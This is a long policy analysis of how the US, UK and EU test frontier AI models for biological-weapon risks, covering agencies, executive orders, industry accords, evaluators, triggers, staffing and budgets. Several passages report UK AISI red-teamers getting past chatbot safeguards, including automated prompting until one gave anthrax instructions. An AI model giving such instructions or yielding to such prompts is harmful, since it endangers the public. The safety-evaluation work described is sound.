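Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 divided the testing among agencies. The AI Safety Institute at NIST became the developers' main contact in government and took charge of voluntary testing, including in biology. The Energy Department took on nuclear risks. Energy, DHS and the institute had to draw up a joint roadmap for classified tests in biology and chemistry, and Energy had to start a pilot project. It is unclear whether the memorandum still applies. Trump did not rescind it when he revoked the 2023 order, but on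 the same day he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. Presidents can keep the outcome of such reviews secret.

The answer may not matter much, because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave a similar job to the institute, by then renamed CAISI. CAISI leads the testing of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that have biological expertise, and developers take part voluntarily. Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed this but, like Pannu and colleagues, wanted CAISI to concentrate on pandemics, partly because of the cost of testing for lesser dangers. She also thought the government should test a very small number of specialised biological models, and that CAISI needed a way to choose them. Both choices depend partly on what attackers are likely to attempt, which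 CAISI has to learn from other agencies.

By contrast, Trump's June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was about hacking and does not mention biology. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency design the scheme, and they need only consult Commerce, the department that houses CAISI. Even that requirement was added late, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the order with its May draft by the lobbying firm BGR Group. A model that was very good at virology but poor at hacking would fall outside the order, though in practice the strongest general models tend to be good at both.

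The government gets its 30 days of access before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. The order expressly rules out any licence or compulsory clearance. An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration finalised the scheme in early August, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

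CAISI's own agreements are probably a better route to a biological test before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in such agreements. The Commerce Department announced the three newer agreements in May, but the details later disappeared from its website, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. Without them, outsiders cannot check how much of the testing concerns biology.

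In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers biosecurity. Each company promised to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but did not sign. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor will examine.

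On 3 December the signatories agreed with officials to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised a roadmap for monitoring their models in areas including biosecurity. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House as saying this monitoring is meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such monitoring guards against AI agents that break into computers, so a model could pass an audit of it and still teach people to grow viruses.

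Trump has turned to the intelligence agencies to assess threats. In October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton's job includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", where SI is the administration's new term for AI (quoted in Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*). According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the Force started work that month on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents. Clayton could in principle compare those reports with secret intelligence about would-be attackers, which neither CAISI nor a company can do alone.

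American officials can also force a model off the market, using powers that Congress did not design for this. They had no power to require a test of Fable 5 before its release. When they feared that users could bypass its safeguards, they raised the matter in informal talks, and the Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. Commerce has since lifted the restriction but can reimpose it, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*. SecureBio expects such improvisation to be more dangerous in biology, where testers can't check whether a model's work is harmful just by running it on a computer.

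Some states have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to use any. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law gives a state official the job of approving a model before release.

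### Advice in Britain and enforcement in Europe

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. It tests models by agreement with their developers and advises ministers. The intelligence services, the police and the defence laboratory at Porton Down know more about possible attackers, and the institute can work with them in secret because it is part of the government. If the institute thought a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, it could argue in private, go to ministers or publish a warning. No AI law lets ministers block the release. In 2024 the government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not yet passed them.

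This weakness may help the institute get access, since a company has less reason to hide a flaw from people who cannot punish it. OpenAI's willingness to let UK AISI examine its safeguards in depth fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. We know of no public case in which the institute's findings threatened a major launch, which would be a much harder test of the relationship.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must assess the risk that a model will help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators,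 except in some cases, such as when a model resembles one they have already shown to be safe. They send the AI Office a report on each model but do not need the office's approval to release it.

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission, which includes the office, can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The EU's powers are much stronger than those of CAISI or UK AISI. But its member states keep responsibility for national security and hold most of the intelligence, so the AI Office probably knows less than CAISI or UK AISI about who might attack.

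### Developers as their own examiners

In all these places, developers still do most of the testing, and there is a good case for this. They have the model snapshots and usage logs, and no outside body could work as fast. The obvious objection is that the same company sets the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result and makes money from the release.

A company can limit this conflict of interest by giving someone inside it the authority to veto its decisions, but few have promised to do so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having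 a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and the frameworks often left unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, scored written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Its use of aviation and nuclear power as models is also open to dispute, because those industries had decades of accidents to learn from. Still, a company that adopted the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the novelty of the field can't fully explain the low scores. California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, but a company that has promised only that it "may consider" a pause can hardly break that promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which means they could all lower their standards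 together without any of them breaking its own rule.

The developers themselves have asked for more outside control. Semafor reported that in June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. Anthropic published a proposal the same month. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the proposal would require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Governments would also prepare society for threats that AI may accelerate, particularly biological and cyber ones.

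OpenAI went further and called for CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, for independent audits, and for whistleblower protection. The Decoder suspects commercial motives as well as real concern, since large companies can afford compulsory reviews, which might also shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Both motives are plausible, and the proposal could be good even if it serves OpenAI's interests.

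Anthropic proposes that developers run the tests and an agency supervise them. The agency would then have to recognise a badly designed test from the developer's own account of it. Its staff would have to notice, and be able to ask about, cases like the trial on Claude Opus 4, where the worrying score appeared to be 125 per cent. OpenAI's proposal would give the government its own results, but every major release would have to wait for a government institute.

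### Governments as examiners

The main argument for letting a government agency do the testing is that it has no model to sell, but its government may still want the model released. In May, Trump put off signing the June order because he worried that it would weaken the American lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Governments also buy AI models and, in the case of Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, accept developers' money.

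Officials can also use a review against a company they dislike. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that the government's role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. He had reason to worry, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Biological tests seem especially open to this abuse. If an agency declared a model dangerous based on classified results, the company could not publish a rebuttal and independent scientists could not check the claim.

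The other difficulty is the short time allowed for review. The May draft of Trump's order allowed up to 90 days, and BGR Group notes that some industry officials wanted 14. An eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's would just have fitted into 90 days if the researchers had recruited everyone in advance, but the final order allows only 30. In that time an agency can run automated tests and consult a few experts, so it will mostly produce the same kinds of evidence as the developer. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a workshop where participants repeatedly complained that the testing of frontier models lags behind the models' abilities.

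*Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Belfer Center report by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was Biden's homeland security adviser, recommends making the tests compulsory. Developers whose models exceed set thresholds for computing power and biological ability would have to evaluate them before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. The same rules would cover automated laboratories, as well as models and laboratories that cross the thresholds only when combined. CAISI or a similar body would set the standards. Companies that had independent audits would get tax credits, preference in government contracts and some legal protection.

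Under the plan, developers could no longer decline a test. They and their auditors would run most of the tests, which is quicker than having CAISI run them all. But the main recommendations do not specify who could stop a release after a bad result. A separate Belfer Center report, *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, lists the authority to stop a deployment among the things American law lacks.

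### Independent evaluators with guaranteed access

SecureBio wants outside organisations to do more of the assessment. Currently, each developer decides whether to give them access, often defines what they may test and is free to ignore what they find. SecureBio proposes that the government require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submitted their models and dealt with the risks would receive a "safe harbor", which would protect them from some legal liability if somebody later misused the model.

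Since the leading American developers all want government customers, such a rule could reach most of their strongest models without a general licensing law. It would not cover a foreign open model that the government never buys. The safe harbour is harder to judge because its effect depends on who sets the standard for the evaluation. It gives a company a reason to look for problems early, which the fear of being sued may now discourage. But if the evaluation is easy to pass, the company gets legal protection with little effort, and victims lose one of the few ways to hold it responsible.

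SecureBio proposes standardising the tests so that a score means the same thing for every model. It already combines several of its own tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen with successive generations of models. A standard test would prevent developers from choosing the evaluator with the easiest test. But everyone would then depend on the same measure, and the link between a high score on a computer-based test and success in the laboratory is still weak. Models also improve so fast that a standard could be out of date within months.

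Independent evaluators have their own conflicts of interest. SecureBio would benefit if the government required the kind of work it does. An evaluator that relies on developers for access or fees also has a reason not to upset them. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 crash, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and the agencies gave many of those securities top marks. To address this, the Belfer Center's report proposes that the government license private auditors and define the safety outcomes they enforce. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of a milder scheme, in which companies would volunteer for checks by expert bodies and earn a seal of approval.

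Private evaluators are somewhat better protected from political pressure than an agency, because a minister can't simply order them to change a result, though licensing would weaken that protection. They can also specialise and hire quickly. But they rarely see classified intelligence, so they can assess what a model does for a given user but not whether such users exist.

Many biological AI tools may go untested, regardless of who is responsible for testing. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials and other experts, calls for secure facilities to test open, specialised biological and frontier models before release. The September accord does not even nominally bind the universities that make many of these tools.

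### Triggers agreed in advance

Even a good test by a trustworthy examiner does not settle what should happen next. In 2023 Raj Panjabi, then the senior White House official for biodefence, learned that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. When the national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once, Panjabi advised him to wait, because the government had already agreed to treat sustained person-to-person spread as the sign of an emergency. His team compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found nothing unusual and did not raise the alarm. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that governments should prepare for AI in the same way, by choosing observable triggers and an action for each. He complains that the September accord lets the companies decide when a risk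 has become serious.

He proposes three:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems |
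| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of DNA synthesisers |

These are much closer to real danger than a question that a chatbot should not have answered. But the first two actions look more like ways of noticing the trigger than responses to it. Independent testing must already be in place for anyone to see that novices have begun to solve expert problems. Watermarks can't reveal who ordered a sequence unless the design tool added them beforehand. In the Cambodian case, the response was an additional measure, billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments. The equivalent for AI might be to withdraw a model, limit it to vetted users or alert DNA suppliers, and somebody would need the power to order it.

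The word "proof" also needs a definition. Suppose a government decided to act once AI doubled the share of beginners who could complete the core laboratory tasks. In Active Site's trial, 6.6 per cent of the people with only the internet did so, so the trigger would be 13.2 per cent. For the usual standard of statistical significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

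n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.132, n is about 320 per group, so the trial would need about 640 people, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. It would need fewer participants if it measured something more people succeed at, such as completing single steps, but officials would learn less about the whole task.

A government can avoid the need for such a large trial by reversing the burden of proof, as Anthropic does with CB-1. The range around Active Site's combined estimate included a doubling of a novice's chances, but the result was far from proof of one. It would not trigger a response under a rule that requires proof of a doubling, but it would under a rule that requires action unless researchers can exclude one. The choice between these rules is political, and it has more effect than any refinement of the test.

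Agreeing on the rule beforehand helps most with political pressure, because an official who wants to help or punish a company would have to break a published promise. It also saves time, because nobody has to negotiate the response as a launch date approaches. It helps less with conflicts of interest if the developer still measures whether the trigger has been reached. SecureBio concedes that better evaluations would not settle who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

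Panjabi's third action also remains incomplete because the White House's screening policy does not cover buyers without federal funding. He wrote in October that a bipartisan Senate bill to expand screening had not advanced since January.

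## The staff that governments need

After the Cambodian bird flu cases, Panjabi could advise the White House to wait because his team knew which emergency-room data to check and what normal figures looked like. Officials watching for a trigger that involves AI would need a wider mix of skills. Their staff would have to get the best performance out of a model, spot biological errors in its answers, and judge whether any real group could use those answers. One person rarely has all these skills, so governments have to hire several kinds of specialist and get them to work together.

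### The jobs that UK AISI advertises

The chemical and biological (Chem-Bio) team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described this work in detail in its job advertisements. *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* (2026) and *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026) are for scientists. *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* and *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* are for people who build the systems that the scientists use.

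| Post | Main duties | Skills required |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Design tests on viruses and other pathogens, write the scoring rules, interpret the results | Doctorate in virology, microbiology or a related field, or equivalent experience; practice in judging misuse risks |
| Machine learning researcher | Measure what specialised biological models can do, study safeguards for them, choose which new models to examine | Hands-on work with models that design or predict proteins, for example; programming; molecular biology |
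| Engineering lead | Build shared systems for running tests, including on secure computers; guide the other engineers | Technical leadership, cloud computing, experience of working at different levels of secrecy |
| Senior software engineer | Build and maintain the software for AI agents and tests | Reliable programming in Python, cloud computing |

The virologist has to turn a vague worry into a test with a clear answer, then judge whether a model's output has scientific merit or only sounds plausible. Few engineers could do this. Experts found calculations in Mythos 5.1's plans that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, using knowledge that a good programmer usually lacks. The virologist does not need to be a machine learning researcher, but must know enough to argue with one about the design of an experiment.

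The machine learning researcher works on the specialised tools that universities often release without testing them for misuse. A protein that looks promising in a model's predictions may do nothing in a test tube, so the researcher has to compare those predictions with published experiments or, where necessary, work with an outside laboratory.

None of the four posts is for a full-time wet-lab scientist, although UK AISI counts laboratory experience as an advantage for the virologist. Not having one seems sensible for a small team, because its own laboratory would stand idle between studies. But at least one member of staff needs to have done wet-lab work, or the team might not notice if an outside laboratory had made a task much easier than it would be for an attacker.

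There is no post for an intelligence analyst either. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), some of UK AISI's employees came from British intelligence agencies, and the Chem-Bio team expects to work more closely with the security services over the next year. An analyst probably does more good inside an intelligence service, where the files are, as long as someone at UK AISI knows what to ask. That person would have to understand both a model's results and the limits of secret evidence, and few people do.

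Both scientists also have to brief senior officials. UK AISI wants a virologist who can "communicate uncertainty without blurring the bottom line", which is difficult. A minister who hears that Active Site's trial found no significant difference between its main groups may conclude that AI does not help beginners in the laboratory, though the trial was too small to show this. A minister who hears only that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps will probably conclude that the trial proved AI does help. A good briefing would give both results and add that the models have improved since the trial.

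### The White House biosecurity team

In August 2026, Ian Duncan of The Washington Post reported that the White House had lost most of its biosecurity specialists. By the end of President Biden's term, as many as 30 people there worked on biosecurity, coordinating the agencies that deal with biological hazards and advising senior officials on the science. The team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned to office, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

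Duncan relied on former officials who spoke anonymously because they feared professional retaliation. Three of them gave the figure of 30, and three said the number of full-time staff had at times fallen to zero. The White House did not address his questions about staffing. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* cites the Post for these figures, so it does not confirm them independently.

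For a while the White House made do with a junior fellow who had no security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees, and an Air Force doctor who had previously advised its medical office. The fellow could not read secret reports about possible attackers, and the CIA employees, who presumably could, had little expertise in biosecurity.

The White House also removed everyone from its Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, then revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. The administration closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and split up the parts of DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that handled biological threats. The Daily Beast mistakenly placed the closed unit at the National Security Agency, which could lead readers to think the government had lost people who intercept communications rather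 than people who coordinate policy for the president.

The government still had specialists in its agencies. In July 2025 OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at its San Francisco headquarters to discuss using AI for biological defence. But the White House had so few people that combining the specialists' advice and turning it into policy was harder. Trump had ordered a new policy on screening DNA purchases, due by August 2025, and the White House released one in November 2026, about 15 months late. A shortage of experts may well have contributed to the delay, though political disagreements could also explain it.

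The White House told Duncan that the Biden-era policy was inadequate and technically limited despite all the staff who had worked on it, which is a fair reason not to judge a government by its headcount. The Atlantic Council also thinks that having a separate pandemic office had divided pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefence, so there was a case for reorganising. Neither point shows that fewer people could do the work. The loss at DHS seems particularly unfortunate because the department produced the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, and a new assessment of engineered pathogens would need people who understand why scientists criticised the first one.

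By August the administration had begun to rebuild. According to Duncan, Politico had reported a new initiative involving the White House's cybersecurity office and a senior health official. But the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year. It also found that the administration had proposed further cuts. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who led the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared.

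### What CAISI's work would cost

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration forced out Collin Burns within days of his appointment, after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Post. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting director.

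The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money. A scientist considering a job there would have to weigh both possibilities.

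No confirmed figure for the size of CAISI's staff appears to be public, but its budget suggests an upper limit. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal year 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, which includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The institute estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts.

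The institute also estimated the annual cost of everything Trump's AI Action Plan asks CAISI to do to keep the government prepared for advanced AI. The fifth figure below is that total minus the cost of the four tasks.

| Task | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government, including joint research and programming contests | $3.5 million |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million |
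| Monitor AI progress and run the tests | $13.7 million |
| Share findings, work with industry and help set international standards | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, other overheads, contracts and computing | about $32 million |
| Total | up to $84 million |

The first four items would cover about 150 people at $350,000 per person. The largest group would write tests, and some of its members could later move to running tests, since the institute expects a good test to last many years. That expectation may be optimistic in biology, where models have already come close to the maximum score on several tests. The institute's allowance of less than $6 million for computing also looks low if CAISI is to get the best performance out of every important model.

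The estimate is rough because it applies the same salary to everyone. The institute acknowledges that this overstates administrators' pay and understates senior engineers' pay. A more serious problem for biology is that the institute expects DHS or the Energy Department to supply some of the specialist knowledge for tests on biological weapons. CAISI could receive the full $84 million and still have trouble judging a virology result if DHS no longer had the right experts to lend.

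The institute thinks that with $26 million, CAISI could run basic tests, including those for biological and chemical weapons, but could do little to guide intelligence collection. Trump's 2027 budget request includes $27 million for CAISI, which would nearly double its operating budget. A House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need.

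### UK AISI's staff and results

UK AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million in government funding. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a budget of around $80 million, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI. In October the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

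The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. This figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs. Testing a model costs much the same in either country, and spending more on programs such as pensions does not mean that the United States needs ten times as many virologists.

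UK AISI's staff have shown they can work fast. In April 2026 they published findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six days after the company announced it. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. UK AISI's red team, which tries to break through safeguards, got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The New York Times also watched four UK AISI experts bombard another chatbot with automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

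These results are good evidence that a government can recruit people able to challenge the best-funded companies. They are weaker evidence of expertise in biology, because someone skilled with language models can get a chatbot to answer a forbidden question, but it takes a microbiologist to judge whether the answer would work. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot easily assess how well its biologists judge such answers.

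### Pay and special hiring powers

Governments can't match what AI companies pay. UK AISI pays most of its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, and some of them turned down packages worth millions to work there. The institute can offer as much as £145,000 by adding a technical allowance to a much lower civil service salary. The highest level in the virologist's advertisement has a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, which nearly doubles the pay without changing the normal salary scale. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base salary, so it comes to about £21,600.

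The allowance can also hide a pay freeze. In the advertisement for a senior software engineer, the base salary at the top level is £76,475, about 2.5 per cent higher, but the allowance is smaller by the same amount, so the total is still £145,000.

Most American civil servants are paid on the General Schedule, where the highest salary in the top grade, GS-15, was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. UK AISI's top technical salary is £145,000, which the New York Times converts to about $195,000, almost exactly the American ceiling. Higher pay therefore can't fully explain why Britain has recruited more successfully. It may still help, because technology companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco, so a British engineer gives up less to join the government.

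Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI had difficulty recruiting testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted it to attract talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of public service. Some of UK AISI's staff use the same phrase. UK AISI offers them early access to unreleased models, contact with senior officials and freedom to publish some of their work, none of which costs much. But with tours of duty, managers must keep finding replacements, and everyone who knows how to interpret a test may leave while it is still in use.

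Pay is probably a smaller obstacle to hiring biologists. Few university virologists earn £145,000, so a government that pays them on the same scale as engineers is making an attractive offer. If it pays only programmers at the higher rate, it may have excellent software but too few people who know what to test. UK AISI uses the same salary range for its virologist and its machine learning researcher.

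American agencies can pay some people more than GS-15 allows. The Institute for Progress suggests that NIST use its powers to appoint senior scientists on a separate pay scale, or hire through the excepted service, which covers jobs outside the normal competitive process. It also wants Congress to create a NIST Foundation, a charity that could fund fellowships with money from philanthropists and industry. These fellowships would not be bound by the federal pay scale, but CAISI would then rely partly on money from an industry whose models it tests.

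The application process can also put off good candidates. NIST told applicants for a CAISI research scientist post to submit a résumé through the government's jobs website, and warned that it would ignore anything after the second page. UK AISI gives candidates for its science posts a practical exercise to do at home, then discusses their answers with them. This process takes longer, but it shows much better whether a virologist can design a test. Special hiring powers help most when an agency also has experts who can judge the candidates.

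### Clearance and citizenship

New recruits who need secret information may wait a long time for clearance to see it. UK AISI's two science posts require Security Check clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years. They also require Developed Vetting, a more thorough check for people who handle the most sensitive material, which typically requires about ten years of residence. UK AISI sponsors people who have no clearance but counts existing clearance as an advantage, which saves time but favours people who have already worked in defence or intelligence.

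In September 2026, about 250 prospective employees of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). That figure does not show how long each person waited. But biologists who need similar clearances may face the same problem, and a good candidate who has to wait for months can easily take another job.

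One remedy is to let new staff begin on unclassified work. Much of a biological evaluation can be done without classified information, including writing most of the software and comparing models with published experiments. Managers can then limit the higher clearances to the few people who compare the results with intelligence, but those people may be unable to tell their colleagues why a test needs to change.

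Citizenship rules shrink the pool further. CAISI required US citizenship for its research scientist post. UK AISI reserves both engineering posts for British nationals, including dual nationals, but says it may be able to hire people of any nationality for the two science posts. In practice, the residence requirement for Developed Vetting would exclude most foreign scientists who had recently arrived. UK AISI has still benefited from flexibility on nationality in other posts. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, and he would also have met CAISI's citizenship requirement.

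NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements as another way to work with CAISI. These might let CAISI bring in some foreign scientists for open research, but guests without clearance could not see the classified part of a threat assessment.

Past employment can also be an obstacle. The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them. The White House treated Burns's time at Anthropic as a reason to remove him. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who helped found UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his shares after he joined. Selling shares removes a direct financial interest but not friendships or habits of thought. Still, a government that excludes everyone who has worked at a frontier developer will struggle to find anyone who knows how such a company might hide a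 weakness in its tests. Requiring people to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about former employers seems a better rule.

### Borrowed staff, national laboratories and contractors

An agency that cannot hire an expert may be able to borrow one. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations, usually for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. They can stay on their home employer's payroll, so the government's pay scale is less of a problem. Agencies can also lend employees to each other without charge. UK AISI also uses secondments.

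These arrangements are quick, but the Institute for Progress thinks they would not be enough even for a small CAISI. The lending agency has its own work to do and may not send its best people. The White House's temporary staff show what can go wrong when borrowed staff replace a permanent team rather than add to it. Borrowing works better if permanent staff know exactly which skill they lack and can pass on what the visitor teaches them.

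The American national laboratories have expertise that would take CAISI years to build. Contractors run Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia for the Energy Department, so most of their scientists are not civil servants and need not be paid on the General Schedule. Many already have clearances, and the laboratories have secure computers. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA is probably the best public evidence that government weapons specialists can work well with an AI company.

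Biology would need specialists from more institutions. The British government's main sources of expertise are the defence laboratory at Porton Down, the UK Health Security Agency and the Animal and Plant Health Agency. It is also putting £1 billion into the public laboratories described in its *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. These laboratories can supply wet-lab scientists when UK AISI needs them, but they also have to investigate outbreaks, so an evaluation that depends on their staff could stop during an epidemic.

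Contractors can provide specialists quickly and for a limited time. The Institute for Progress sets aside about a tenth of CAISI's staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants. The faulty formula in Battelle's work on the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment shows the risk of relying too much on contractors. An agency needs at least a few employees who could do the contractor's calculations themselves, or it will learn about such mistakes only if outsiders happen to check.

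### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab that will avoid some of these obstacles by being an independent non-profit organisation. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees it as part of a strategy of creating AI institutions outside existing departments. According to what appears to be the government's own description, published in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will recruit from industry and universities, as UK AISI does, and have enough autonomy to move as fast as a leading company. A scientific advisory committee from universities, industry and charities will support it.

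The lab's first projects will aim to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will work with the public laboratories and the medicines regulator. This work is mainly defensive, so it should do more to limit the spread of an outbreak than to show how likely one is. It may still help with assessment indirectly, because scientists who use AI every day to design treatments will learn where its predictions fail in the laboratory, and UK AISI needs that knowledge to interpret its tests.

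The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models, will collaborate on research. The government hopes philanthropists will also contribute.

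The companies' £200 million is worth less to the lab than the same amount in cash, because the lab can't use credits to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. The credits also probably cost the companies less than their stated value. Public money will have to cover most of the salaries and laboratory work. If the lab spread its £100 million evenly over five years and hired only people on UK AISI's top technical salary, each would cost about £167,000 a year with pension contributions. The £20 million a year would then pay for at most 120 people, with no money left for experiments.

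Accepting the credits is still reasonable, since the lab has to use the best models to study what they can do for biology. But if its staff build their software and methods around Claude or GPT-Rosalind, switching to another model later will be slow and expensive. The credits will also run out, perhaps just when the lab's public health partners have come to rely on its systems. The companies would then be in a strong position to set the price.

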